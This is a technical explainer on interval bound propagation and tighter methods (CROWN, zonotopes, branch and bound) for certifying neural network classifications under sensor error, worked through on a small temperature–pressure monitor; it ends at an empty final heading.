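An engineer choosing sensors may want to know how much measurement error the decision can withstand. *UnbiasedNets* (2023) defines the noise tolerance of a correctly classified input as the largest noise that can't change its class. In use, the correct class is unknown, so the practical measure is the largest error that leaves the prediction unchanged.

For the monitor, let both half-widths grow or shrink by a factor s, which makes them 0.2s and 0.1s. Then h1 = 1.5 ± 0.3s and h2 = 0.5 ± 0.3s, as long as both ReLUs stay on. The lower limits of A's margins are

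A over B: 1 − 0.6s

A over C: 0.5 − 0.6s.

Both are positive if s is below 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83. Repeating the calculation with the logit rule and with exact margins gives:

| Method | Largest factor s | Tolerable error in °C and in kPa | Class that sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit rule | 0.42 | ± 0.83 | C |
| Margin rule with IBP | 0.83 | ± 1.67 | C |
| Exact margins | 1.67 | ± 3.33 | B |

The stated errors correspond to s = 1, which is too large for the first two methods to guarantee the classification, but the exact analysis shows that the sensors could be less accurate without changing it. Under IBP, C appears to be the closest rival, but as the errors grow, the first tie is between A and B, at about 56.7 °C and 113.3 kPa.

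Larger networks have no such formula for s, but a program can find it by bisection. The program tries the midpoint of the range, then keeps the upper or lower half depending on whether the bounds certify the class. This works because a wider input box never gives narrower IBP bounds. Twenty trials locate s to within about a millionth of the starting range and take about as much computation as forty ordinary forward passes.

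*FANNet* (2019) does something similar with an exact search, reducing the noise until it finds no change of class. In its example network, no correctly classified test input changed class with noise of ±11% or less, while some withstood 50%. The search considered only whole-number percentages, so it doesn't cover the values in between. Because tolerance varies between inputs, a single figure for a network describes its most fragile test case, and a tolerance calculated for one reading may not hold for the next.

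A single factor s also does not show how the sensors differ. Liu and colleagues use the width allowed for each feature to measure how robust the prediction is to changes in that feature. For the monitor, IBP certifies A if the half-widths of x1 and x2 add up to less than 0.25, but they currently add up to 0.3. Certifying A with the current thermometer would therefore require a gauge accurate to better than ± 1 kPa, and certifying it with the current gauge would require a thermometer accurate to better than ± 1.5 °C.

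Calibrating the thermometer to ± 0.8 °C, as considered earlier, would be enough to certify A. But A's true margin over C doesn't depend on temperature, so paying for the calibration would only compensate for a loose calculation. A tighter calculation would certify A with the existing thermometer.

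## Why output intervals become too wide

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives class A's margin over class C a lower limit of −0.1, although the true minimum is 0.3. Each hidden neuron's interval is exact, but IBP passes on only its two limits, which discards information about which neuron values can occur together. How much width this adds depends on the network's weights, depth and architecture.

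### Errors that should cancel

With both ReLUs on, A's margin over C is 2·x2 − 0.5. The temperature x1 cancels, which leaves a half-width of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. IBP instead finds half-widths of 0.3 for h1 and for h2 and adds them to get 0.6:

| Source of error | Exact half-width | Half-width from IBP |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, x1 | 0 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Pressure, x2 | 0.2 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Total | 0.2 | 0.6 |

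All of the excess comes from the thermometer's error. A higher temperature raises h1 and h2 equally, so the two changes cancel in the margin, but IBP misses this because it counts the error separately in each neuron. This is called the dependency problem. The pressure error also affects both neurons, but it causes no excess because a higher pressure raises h1 and lowers h2. Both changes raise the margin, so IBP is correct to add them.

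Mao and colleagues prove a general version of this rule for two affine layers with no activation function between them. IBP gives exact ranges for every input box if and only if no two paths between the same input and output have opposite signs, where a path's sign is the sign of the product of its weights. The monitor does not meet this condition because the two paths from temperature to the margin have products of 1 and −1, although both paths from pressure have a product of 1.

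Few networks meet this condition by chance. If the two layers combine into a table of d × d non-zero weights, a designer who wants exact intervals can choose only 2d − 1 of the d² signs freely. For ten inputs and ten outputs, that is 19 signs out of 100.

### Wrapping

Suppose two inputs each lie in [−1, 1], so the possible points fill a square, and a layer rotates this square by 45°. The corners now lie on the axes, √2 from the centre, so the smallest axis-aligned box around the rotated square has a half-width of √2. Half of that box's area consists of points the layer cannot output.

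If the next layer also rotates by 45°, IBP rotates the whole box, including the impossible points, and puts a larger box around the result. The half-width grows by a factor of √2 in each layer and reaches 32 after ten layers. This growth is called the wrapping effect. The exact half-width after ten layers is 1, because the true set is still a square of the original size and the total rotation of 450° makes its sides parallel to the axes again. ReLUs don't necessarily prevent the wrapping effect, because added constants can keep every value positive, and ReLUs leave positive values unchanged.

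The monitor has a mild form of the same problem. The possible pairs of h1 and h2 fill a tilted rectangle with an area of 0.16, but their box has an area of 0.36. The margin of −0.1 comes from a corner of the box that lies outside the rectangle.

Wrapping can make intervals grow even when the network reduces every error. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example in which each step rotates a pair of values by 45°, shrinks them by 15% and adds a new input with an error of up to ε. The true error never exceeds 4.7ε, but the interval's half-width after t steps is 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1), which is about 22,700ε after 50 steps.

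### Unstable ReLUs

An unstable ReLU loses information even if the layers around it cause no cancellation. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) illustrates this with the rectangle of input and output pairs that IBP allows. If z lies in [−1, 1], ReLU(z) lies in [0, 1], so the rectangle includes the impossible pair of input −1 and output 1.

Output intervals can become too wide when a later layer combines z and ReLU(z), as a residual connection does, because interval arithmetic treats the two values as independent. For z in [−1, 1], the exact range of ReLU(z) − z is [0, 1], because the expression equals ReLU(−z). Interval arithmetic instead gives [0, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−1, 2].

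The monitor has no unstable ReLUs, so they can't explain its loose margin. Unstable ReLUs are also rare in the image classifiers researchers usually study, where Mao and colleagues report that about 1% of neurons are unstable for typical perturbations. But sensor intervals may be much wider than those perturbations, and widening the input intervals can make more ReLUs unstable but never fewer.

### Growth with depth

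For a chain of affine layers, the half-widths show where the information goes. With two layers and input half-widths r,

exact half-width = |W₂W₁|·r

IBP half-width = |W₂|·|W₁|·r.

The exact calculation multiplies the weight matrices before taking absolute values, so terms with opposite signs can cancel. Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes the absolute values of each layer's weights before multiplying, so these terms cannot cancel. Each additional layer adds a factor to both products.

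Mao and colleagues calculate the resulting excess for networks with random weights, as they are before training. If d neurons separate two affine layers, each output sums d paths with random signs. Most of the terms cancel, so the exact sum grows roughly as √d, but the sum of absolute values, which IBP uses, grows as d. For d = 500, the IBP interval is on average about 18 times as wide as the exact one. The excess multiplies with depth, so six such layers make the intervals more than 5,600 times too wide. ReLUs reduce the excess by a factor of only about √2 in a wide two-layer network.

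Ordinary training doesn't remove this excess width. In an image classifier trained to resist attacks, but without interval bounds, the output intervals from interval bound propagation (IBP) were about 1,000 times too wide. Training with IBP bounds reduced this to about 1.25 times, but accuracy fell from 81% to 63%.

### Measuring the excess

A wide interval isn't necessarily a loose one, so measuring looseness means comparing the interval with the range that the network really covers.

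The simplest way to measure excess width is to compare the computed interval with sampled outputs. In *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) divide the width of the computed interval by the width of the sampled range. This ratio can overstate the excess width because samples can miss the extremes, but it never understates it. For example, IBP gives the exact range of [−100, 100] for the sum of 100 inputs, each in [−1, 1]. But 1,000 random samples typically reach only about ±19, so the ratio would be about five when it should be one. With many inputs, it is better to search for the extremes than to sample at random.

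Another method uses the slope of the margin with respect to each input, which standard neural network software can compute in one backward pass. For the monitor, the calculation is:

1. At the reading, A's margin over C has a slope of 0 for x1 and 2 for x2.
2. Multiplying the absolute slopes by the half-widths and adding gives 0 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. This is how far the margin can really fall.
3. IBP's lower limit is 0.5 − (−0.1) = 0.6 below the margin at the reading.
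4. The looseness is 0.6/0.2 = 3.

Xie and Alanwar use this measure with equal half-widths. The measure is exact for the monitor because no ReLU switches within the box, but it is approximate when one does. On a small digit classifier, Mao and colleagues found that a similar slope-based estimate was within about 0.5% of the true value for pixel changes of up to 0.05, and within 2.2% at 0.1.

Repeating the comparison at every layer shows where the excess width arises. The monitor's hidden neurons have a looseness of 1, so all of its excess width comes from the final subtraction.

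### What intervals can never prove

Networks with different weights can compute the same function but give different output intervals. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that choosing the weights well cannot always keep these intervals from becoming too wide.

Their first theorem concerns ReLU networks with one hidden layer that classify points at 2, 4, 6 and so on along a line, with labels alternating between −1 and 1. The network must output each point's label exactly, and interval arithmetic must prove that the output keeps the right sign up to a distance α on either side of the point. No such network can meet both requirements for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, however many neurons it has. This rules out nine or more points for α = 0.5 and 25 or more for α = 0.1.

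For example, suppose a network's output zigzags between −1 and 1 with a slope that alternates between 1 and −1. Each turn needs a neuron that changes the slope by 2. If every neuron switches on as x increases and then stays on, after five turns the absolute values of the active neurons' slopes add up to 1 + 5 × 2 = 11, although their combined slope is still only 1 or −1. Over an interval with a half-width of 0.5, the sum of these neurons varies by ± 0.5, but IBP gives ± 5.5, which is far more than the output's maximum distance of 1 from zero. Neurons that switch on as x decreases can produce some of the turns instead, but the proof shows that the bounds are still too wide at one end of the line or the other.

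Mirman and colleagues give a formula for a one-hidden-layer network that classifies these points correctly at every distance below 1, so the limit applies only to what interval arithmetic can prove.

Their second theorem covers ReLU networks of any depth and needs only three points, at −2, 0 and 2, with labels −1, 1 and −1. They call a classifier completely provable if interval arithmetic proves the right label at every radius below half the distance between the closest points. Here, that means every radius below 1. The proof that no ReLU network achieves this goes as follows:

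1. Suppose that one does. Its output is positive everywhere between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it is 0 at both −1 and 1.
2. A separate theorem shows that if a ReLU network has the same output at two points, there is some interval strictly between them for which IBP's result includes that output.
3. There is therefore an interval strictly inside (−1, 1) for which IBP's result includes 0.
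4. That interval lies within some radius below 1 of the middle point. A wider input interval never gives a narrower result, so IBP fails at that radius too, which contradicts the assumption.

The function 1 − |x|, which a network can compute as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), shows how much precision IBP can lose. For inputs in [−r, r], the function is always positive if r < 1. IBP gives the output interval [1 − 2r, 1], so it proves the output is positive only if r < 0.5.

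### Why good networks still exist

Two earlier theorems seem to contradict this. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) prove in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance δ, some ReLU network has IBP limits within δ of the function's exact range on every box in the region. Their construction cuts the function into thin horizontal slices and approximates each with a small network whose output stays within its slice, even under interval arithmetic, so at most four slices can add to the error.

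*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to most common activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh, and applies it to classifiers. If an ideal continuous classifier assigns one class throughout each box and its output never touches the decision boundary there, then some network assigns the same class at the centre of each box and can be proved by interval arithmetic to assign it throughout the box.

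The theorems are compatible because the approximation always leaves some tolerance δ, which complete provability does not allow. In the three-point problem, the output must approach 0 as the radius approaches 1, so any fixed δ eventually becomes too large. If the boxes stop short of the boundary, the ideal output stays some minimum distance from 0, and a small enough δ works.

A small network shows this for the same three points. It uses a step function from Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, who prove that IBP bounds the step exactly:

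s(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 10·ReLU(x + 1))

f(x) = s(x) + s(−x) − 1.5.

The step s is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 by x = −0.9 and stays there. For the middle interval [−0.9, 0.9], IBP gives exactly 1 for both steps, so f is 0.5. For [−2.9, −1.1] and [1.1, 2.9], one step is 0 and the other is 1, so f is −0.5. IBP therefore proves all three labels at a radius of 0.9. A radius of 0.99 would need a weight of 100 instead of 10, and no finite weight would work for every radius below 1.

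Whether a network can provably separate two classes of measurements depends on the gap between their boxes. Suppose one fault gives pressure readings of 102 kPa or less and another gives 108 kPa or more. With a gauge accurate to ± 2 kPa, the first fault's boxes end at 104 kPa and the second's begin at 106 kPa, so a network that provably separates the faults must exist. If the two faults' readings were only 3 kPa apart, the boxes would overlap, and no classifier could give the right answer throughout both.

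A suitable network can be hard to find. The constructions can need exponentially many neurons, and Wang and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard. Still, when IBP fails on a trained classifier whose boxes are well separated, the theorems imply that other weights would have worked.

Real computers store numbers with limited precision, which changes the theory. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, prove that a network using such numbers can match the exact range of any rounded function on every box within [−1, 1] in each input, with no δ. The proof for three points does not apply here because it relies on continuity, and a function of stored numbers can jump from negative to positive between neighbouring values without passing through 0. In practice, provably robust networks are still much less accurate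 than ordinary ones. On a standard set of small photographs, Hwang and colleagues report accuracy above 99% for the best ordinary networks and below 63% for the best provably robust ones.

### Monotone networks

The easiest way to avoid cancellation is to use only non-negative weights, with activation functions that never decrease. Every neuron's value is then lowest when all inputs are at their lower limits and highest when all are at their upper limits, so IBP gives the exact range of every output. For example, if an alarm score should rise with both temperature and pressure, two ordinary evaluations of the network are enough to find the score's range, one at 58 °C and 108 kPa and one at 62 °C and 112 kPa. An input that should lower the score can enter with its sign reversed.

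Non-negative weights greatly restrict what a network can learn, and Mao and colleagues note that they reduce performance. Exact logits also don't guarantee exact margins, because subtracting one increasing score from another can reintroduce cancellation. An alarm with a single score avoids this problem.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) can give intervals that are too wide even when the function is increasing. For example, the larger of x and y increases with both, but a ReLU network might compute it as y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs lie in [0, 1], IBP gives [0, 2] instead of [0, 1], because y appears with both signs. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network gives exact bounds for this function on every box, even with the most precise method that treats each neuron separately. With only one input, they prove that IBP can be exact for any increasing function made of straight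 segments, if the network builds it from steps.

Fingerhut and colleagues relax the restriction by subtracting one increasing network from another. The lower limit of the result is the first network's lowest value minus the second's highest, and the upper limit is the first network's highest value minus the second's lowest. IBP gives the same limits, but evaluating the two networks at opposite corners of the box was about ten times faster.

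When a function is written as the difference of two increasing functions, the choice of those two functions affects the width of the output interval. For example, 1 − |x − 1| rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 2. Writing it as x − 2·ReLU(x − 1) gives [−2, 2], while min(x, 1) − ReLU(x − 1) gives [−1, 1]. No pair of increasing functions gives a width below 2, because the function rises by 1 and falls by 1. The exact range is [0, 1], so this method always gives an interval at least twice as wide as necessary for this function.

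In tests on a function of one input, the interval was on average 17% wider than the sampled range with four layers and 5% wider with eight. CROWN's interval was 26% wider with eight layers. Shallow networks did worse in another test, where the ratio was 5.9 with two layers and 1.2 with eight. Training had penalised wide intervals. The networks in all the tests predicted numbers, so the results don't show how well the design would classify.

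### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a stored state, so it could classify a long record of sensor readings. Each update acts like another layer, and any wrapping compounds over the whole record. But if the update multiplies each part of the state by its own non-negative number, it doesn't mix or rotate the state. A moving average such as

h(t) = 0.9·h(t−1) + 0.1·x(t)

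keeps a half-width of 2 °C forever if the readings and the initial state are accurate to ± 2 °C. That is the exact answer, because every weight is positive.

Xie and Alanwar prove a similar result for models such as Mamba, which compute the multipliers from the input. Each multiplier and each added term has its own interval. If these intervals are taken as given and treated as independent, repeating the update adds no excess width. Any excess width comes from computing the intervals.

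The tests used small two-layer models that classify film reviews, and the criteria were fixed before the main runs. In one test, up to 4,096 words of neutral licence text preceded each review, and every number representing a word had a tiny interval. In another, only one word varied, and the largest change for which the classification stayed provable was measured.

| State update | Models | Result |
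|---|---|---|
| Non-negative multipliers | Mamba, and simplified versions of S4D and minGRU | Median looseness changed by a factor of only 0.69 to 1.06 between 256 and 4,096 words of added text |
| Rotation | S4D with complex numbers | Looseness averaged 4.8 × 10⁶⁵ even without added text |
| Gates that depend on the state | LSTM and GRU | The largest provable change to one word shrank more than 8,000-fold within 16 words, and was zero from 128 words |

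The rotating model shows that the box shape caused the problem. When Xie and Alanwar ran the same model with discs, which keep their shape when rotated, its looseness stayed between 5,200 and 6,200 at every length. In the LSTM and GRU models, small errors typically died out over time, but the interval calculation made them grow. Contrary to one prediction, the looseness of these two models did not grow tenfold with the length of the added text.

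Even with non-negative multipliers, looseness ranged from 508 to 178,000 in models trained without interval bounds. It stayed constant over time but was far too high for realistic errors, and none of these models' classifications could be proved when words could be replaced by synonyms. Training with interval bounds reduced the looseness to about 2. An engineer who chooses a model with non-negative multipliers for sensor records therefore avoids growth over time, but still has to deal with the excess from the other layers.

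## Getting tighter bounds when plain intervals leave the class undecided

For the monitor, interval bound propagation (IBP) gives class A's margin over class C a lower limit of −0.1, although the true minimum is 0.3. Several methods can close this gap without changing the network or the sensors. The method that needs the least computation runs IBP again on smaller boxes. The one that needs the most can take exponential time, but if it finishes, it determines whether class A always scores higher than class C.

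### Splitting the input box

An engineer can cut the input box in two and run IBP on each half. Every point of the box lies in at least one half, so if A wins throughout both halves, it wins throughout the box. The monitor has two intervals to choose from, and cutting each at its midpoint gives these results:

| Half | h1 | h2 | Lower limit of A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 to 60 °C | [1.2, 1.6] | [0.2, 0.6] | 1.2 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |
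| 60 to 62 °C | [1.4, 1.8] | [0.4, 0.8] | 1.4 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.1 |
| 108 to 110 kPa | [1.2, 1.7] | [0.3, 0.8] | 1.2 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.1 |
| 110 to 112 kPa | [1.3, 1.8] | [0.2, 0.7] | 1.3 − 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.1 |

Splitting the temperature interval in half certifies A, because A's margin over B, 2·h2, is also positive in both halves. Splitting the pressure interval instead leaves readings from 108 to 110 kPa undecided.

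Splitting a feature's interval into pieces shrinks the excess width from that feature in proportion to the width of the pieces. If the temperature interval is split into k equal pieces, IBP's lower limit in every piece is 0.3 − 0.4/k, which is 0.1 for two pieces, 0.2 for four and 0.29 for forty.

If some pieces are still undecided, a program can split them again. Adam and Likas (2023), in *A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance*, do this for neural classifiers with SIVIA, an algorithm from 1993. SIVIA searches for the inputs that produce an output in a chosen range. It keeps every box whose computed outputs all lie in that range and discards every box whose outputs all lie outside it. It halves the remaining boxes and repeats the test until they reach a preset minimum width.

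Splitting needs a minimum width because it can never fully decide a box that contains a real decision boundary. Suppose the pressure gauge were accurate only to ± 6 kPa. Splitting would separate pressures below 105 kPa, where C scores higher than A, from pressures above it, where A scores higher than C, but a thin strip around 105 kPa would always remain undecided.

The number of boxes grows very quickly with the number of features. Halving every interval once gives 4 boxes for the monitor but over a million for 20 sensors. Adam and Likas describe the amount of computation SIVIA needs as intolerable at around 10 inputs.

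Their solution is to let one feature vary and hold the others at their measured values. For one iris flower, a small network's output for the correct species stayed between 0.8 and 1 over about 30% of the range of petal lengths, and over the whole range of sepal widths. This calculation is fast and shows which measurements matter for a prediction, but it proves nothing about errors in several measurements at once.

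### Choosing which feature to split

The simplest rule is to split the widest interval, measured on the scale the network uses. For the monitor, this correctly selects temperature, whose half-width is 0.2, compared with 0.1 for pressure. But a wide interval may have little effect on the output, so another rule is to multiply each half-width by the absolute slope of the margin with respect to that feature, and split the interval with the largest product.

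For the monitor, the slope rule picks the wrong feature to split. A's margin over C has a slope of 0 for temperature and 2 for pressure, so the rule selects pressure. But all of the variation due to pressure is real, so splitting can't remove it, and all of the excess width comes from temperature. A better rule compares the width IBP attributes to each feature with the width that feature actually causes. For temperature, IBP attributes 0.4 and the actual width is 0. For pressure, both are 0.2.

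A program can also try splitting each feature and keep the split whose worse half has the highest lower limit. With 20 sensors, choosing each split takes 40 IBP runs, which is still little computation for a small network.

### Linear bound propagation

IBP stores two numbers for each neuron, a lower and an upper bound. Linear bound propagation instead bounds each neuron by linear functions of the inputs, so opposing effects of the same input can still cancel. The best-known version is CROWN.

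A ReLU that is on throughout the box returns its input unchanged, and one that is off throughout returns 0. Both are already linear, so only unstable ReLUs need an approximation. Suppose a ReLU's input a lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. CROWN uses the bounds

α·a ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l),

where α is any number from 0 to 1. The upper line meets the ReLU's graph at a = l, where both are 0, and at a = u, where both are u. The lower line touches the graph at a = 0 and is never above it.

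To find a lower limit for a margin, the program works backwards from the output:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each neuron with its lower line if its weight is positive and its upper line if its weight is negative. Each replacement can only reduce the result, so the bound stays sound.
3. Substitute the formulas from the affine layer before it and collect the terms.
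4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
5. Set each input to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if it is negative.

An upper limit requires the opposite choices in steps 2 and 5.

Both of the monitor's ReLUs are on throughout the box, so step 2 involves no approximation. Substituting their formulas gives

(x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) − 0.5 = 2·x2 − 0.5.

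The temperature cancels in step 3, before the program uses any interval. With x2 in [0.4, 0.6], the exact range of the margin is [0.3, 0.7], so A is a certified decision.

A lower temperature shows what happens with an unstable ReLU. If the thermometer reads 55 ± 2 °C, x1 is 0.5 ± 0.2 and x1 − x2 lies in [−0.3, 0.3]. The upper line for h2 is then 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.15, so A's margin over C is at least

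(x1 + x2) − 0.5(x1 − x2) − 0.15 − 0.5 = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.65.

The lowest value of this formula is 0.1, at x1 = 0.3 and x2 = 0.4, and the true minimum is 0.2. CROWN therefore excludes C, but IBP cannot because its lower bound is −0.1. Neither method can certify A at this temperature, because A and B tie wherever h2 is off.

The upper limit of the same margin depends on α. It is 0.8 with α = 0 and 0.7, the exact value, with α = 1. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound, so a program can try many values and keep the tightest bound. A version called α-CROWN repeatedly adjusts α in whichever direction tightens the bound.

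CROWN takes more computation than IBP because it needs limits l and u for every ReLU before it can draw the lines. A program can take these limits from IBP, which is fast, or run the backward calculation separately for each hidden neuron, which usually gives tighter limits. Faza and colleagues also found that CROWN needed much more memory than IBP in the software library they used.

CROWN occasionally gives a looser limit than IBP. For a single ReLU with inputs in [−1, 2], CROWN with α = 1 gives a lower limit of −1, while IBP gives 0. Both limits are sound, so it is safe to run both methods and keep the tighter one.

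The way a formula is written also affects how tight the bounds are, especially if it multiplies uncertain quantities. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) gives an example from control theory in which an expression must never be positive. Interval arithmetic gives [−5.75, 1.5] for the usual form. An equivalent form that adds the terms before multiplying by their common factor gives [−5, 0], which proves that the expression is never positive.

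### Affine arithmetic and zonotopes

Affine arithmetic gives each source of error its own symbol and keeps these symbols throughout the calculation. Each symbol stands for an unknown number between −1 and 1. The monitor's inputs become

x1 = 1.0 + 0.2·e1

x2 = 0.5 + 0.1·e2,

where e1 is the thermometer's error and e2 is the gauge's. The hidden neurons are then

h1 = 1.5 + 0.2·e1 + 0.1·e2

h2 = 0.5 + 0.2·e1 − 0.1·e2.

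A's margin over C is h1 − h2 − 0.5. The e1 terms cancel, leaving 0.5 + 0.2·e2, which again gives the exact range [0.3, 0.7].

Such formulas describe a set of points called a zonotope. For h1 and h2, the zonotope is the tilted rectangle of possible values, which IBP replaces with a box more than twice as large.

For an unstable ReLU, the program uses a linear formula and adds a new symbol to cover the approximation error. For the monitor at 55 °C, this gives

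h2 = 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.075 + 0.075·e3.

As e3 goes from −1 to 1, the sum of the last two terms goes from 0 to 0.15, which covers the gap between the ReLU and the line 0.5(x1 − x2). The lower limit for A's margin over C is 0.1, the same as CROWN's, because both methods use the same upper line for h2.

The symbols can also represent an error that several sensors share, such as the calibration error common to the two thermometers described earlier. IBP can cancel such an error only in the first affine layer. A zonotope keeps the error's symbol through every later layer, so the error can still cancel there. CROWN can also cancel the error in later layers if the engineer uses the shared error and each sensor's own error as the network's inputs and adds an affine layer at the start that computes the true temperatures from them.

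The main drawback of affine arithmetic is that every unstable ReLU adds a symbol, so a large network can accumulate thousands. Programs limit this by merging several small terms into one new term. The result is still sound, but merging discards the information about which quantities shared those errors.

Harapanahalli and colleagues also mention Taylor models, which use polynomials instead of linear formulas. They give tighter bounds but take more computation.

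### Complete methods

IBP, CROWN and zonotopes are incomplete methods, so they may fail to prove that a class wins everywhere even when it does. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, defines a complete verifier as one that computes the exact minimum of each margin. In practice, the verifier can stop once it proves that every minimum is positive, which certifies the class, or finds an input with a negative margin, which shows that the reading is ambiguous.

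Most complete verifiers use branch and bound. They compute bounds on the margin over a region and discard the region if the lower bound is positive. If a search finds an input with a negative margin, they stop and report it. Otherwise, they split the region in two and repeat on each part.

A verifier can divide the input box, or it can divide the problem according to whether an unstable ReLU is on or off. For the monitor at 55 °C, only h2 is unstable:

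- **h2 on:** A's margin over C is 2·x2 − 0.5, which is at least 0.3.
- **h2 off:** the margin is x1 + x2 − 0.5, which is at least 0.2.

The smaller limit, 0.2, is the true minimum. k unstable ReLUs have up to 2ᵏ combinations of on and off, over a billion for 30 neurons, but good bounds let the verifier discard most of them early. The process always ends because the network is linear once every ReLU is fixed as on or off.

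Mixed-integer programming states the same problem as a set of linear constraints. For a ReLU with input a and output h, these are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ a − l(1 − d),

where d must be 0 or 1. Setting d = 1 forces h to equal a, and setting d = 0 forces h to be 0. A general-purpose optimiser then minimises the margin over all the inputs and all the values of d. If d could take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints would allow the region between the ReLU and CROWN's upper line, so forcing d to be a whole number is what makes the answer exact.

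Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logical search with arithmetic. They assume that certain neurons are on or off, then check whether any counterexample is still possible. If not, they record the assumptions that ruled it out and never try that combination again. Marabou, the verifier used in the satellite reaction-wheel study, is an SMT solver.

All these methods can take exponentially long in the worst case. A benchmark described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, shows why, because it turns a well-known hard problem into questions about ReLU networks. The problem, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "p or q or not r". One way to build the network is as follows:

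1. Give each variable an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false.
2. For each condition, add a neuron that outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. For "p or q or not r", this is ReLU(r − p − q).
3. Let y1 be 1 minus the sum of these neurons. If every input is 0 or 1, y1 equals 1 only when all the conditions hold.
4. Let y2 be the sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the inputs x. This is 0 if every input is exactly 0 or 1, and positive otherwise.

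The margin y1 − y2 can reach 1 only if some choice of values satisfies every condition. A program that quickly finds the exact maximum of any network's margin could therefore quickly solve any 3-SAT problem. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so finding the exact range of a ReLU network is NP-hard.

### What current verifiers can settle

Worst cases do not show how verifiers perform on typical networks. The 2026 competition gave each program a fixed time for each problem, such as 116 seconds for the collision-avoidance networks. These are some of the results:

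| Task | Uncertain inputs | Network parameters | Problems settled by the best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft how to avoid collisions | 5 | 13,000 | 100% |
| Estimating an aircraft part's remaining life from sensor records | 400 to 800 | 60,000 to 262,000 | 100% |
| Generating a road image and judging the distance it shows | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million | 95% |
| Classifying digits and small photographs (CORA benchmark) | 784 or 3,072 | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 84% |
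| Classifying photographs into 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 80% |

A problem counts as settled if the program proves the property or finds a valid counterexample. The task that uses sensor records is most like the monitor, although its robustness problems vary only 2 to 16 of the inputs at once. The image-generating networks are by far the largest in the table, but programs settled 20 of their 21 problems, so programs may be able to settle problems on a large network if few of its inputs are uncertain.

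The percentages depend on how the organisers and participants chose the problems. For example, the 100-class benchmark leaves out images that CROWN can verify by itself. Another deliberately includes problems that the leading program, α,β-CROWN, had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds, and the best result on that benchmark was 63%.

α,β-CROWN won the competition with 2,344 points. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 2,279. Both combine linear bounds with branch and bound and run on graphics processors, as Ladner and colleagues report for the best programs generally.

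How a network was trained also matters. De Palma notes that although verifiers have steadily improved, they usually can't produce proofs in a reasonable time for networks trained only to resist specific attacks.

### A comparison on engineering models

Faza and colleagues compared IBP and CROWN with three other ways to obtain output intervals. The naive approach trains a network to output the interval's limits directly. The second uses networks with interval weights. The third, optimisation, trains an ordinary network on exact values, then searches numerically for its lowest and highest outputs over each input interval. All the networks predict physical quantities instead of classes, so the results concern regression.

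The simplest test had one input and used noisy data from the function sin(2x)·e⁻ˣ + 1. With 50 training examples, the averages over ten runs were:

| Method | Error in lower limit | Error in upper limit | Share of true interval covered | Run time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.023 | 0.026 | 91% | 0.09 |
| IBP | 0.029 | 0.027 | 83% | 0.001 |
| CROWN | 0.033 | 0.049 | 71% | 0.02 |
| Interval weights | 0.019 | 0.019 | 93% | 0.28 |
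| Optimisation | 0.043 | 0.053 | 46% | 213 |

Optimisation took about 750 times as long as the slowest of the other methods. CROWN took about 20 times as long as IBP. The naive and interval-weight networks ran on a different software library, so their times are not directly comparable with those of IBP and CROWN.

Two sound methods missed part of the true intervals because their bounds are guaranteed only for the trained network, which approximates the real function. Each method trained its own network, so the table doesn't show which method would give the tightest bounds for the same network.

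The accuracy figures put optimisation at a disadvantage because it learned only from the midpoints of the training intervals and so ignored the noise. Even so, it was more accurate than CROWN with 25 training examples, contrary to the paper's text. In a second test, every method learned from individual data points. Optimisation was then about as accurate as the best alternatives, but still much slower. With 50 examples, it covered 46% of the true intervals on average, compared with about 53% for the naive and interval-weight networks.

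The larger tests used physical equations with 100 or more uncertain inputs, for which optimisation was too slow to run. In the one-dimensional problem, CROWN had the smallest errors when it could learn from 500 true intervals. When Faza and colleagues instead built training intervals by grouping similar data points, some runs of IBP and the interval-weight networks failed to converge, which they attribute to the dependency problem. With these grouped intervals, a version of CROWN that learned only the midpoints did best in the one-dimensional problem, and the midpoint version of IBP did best in the two-dimensional problem.

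For a classifier already in use, IBP and CROWN are the only methods in this comparison that give sound bounds without retraining. Optimisation doesn't need retraining either, but it may miss the true minimum and so overestimate the margin.

### Which method to try first

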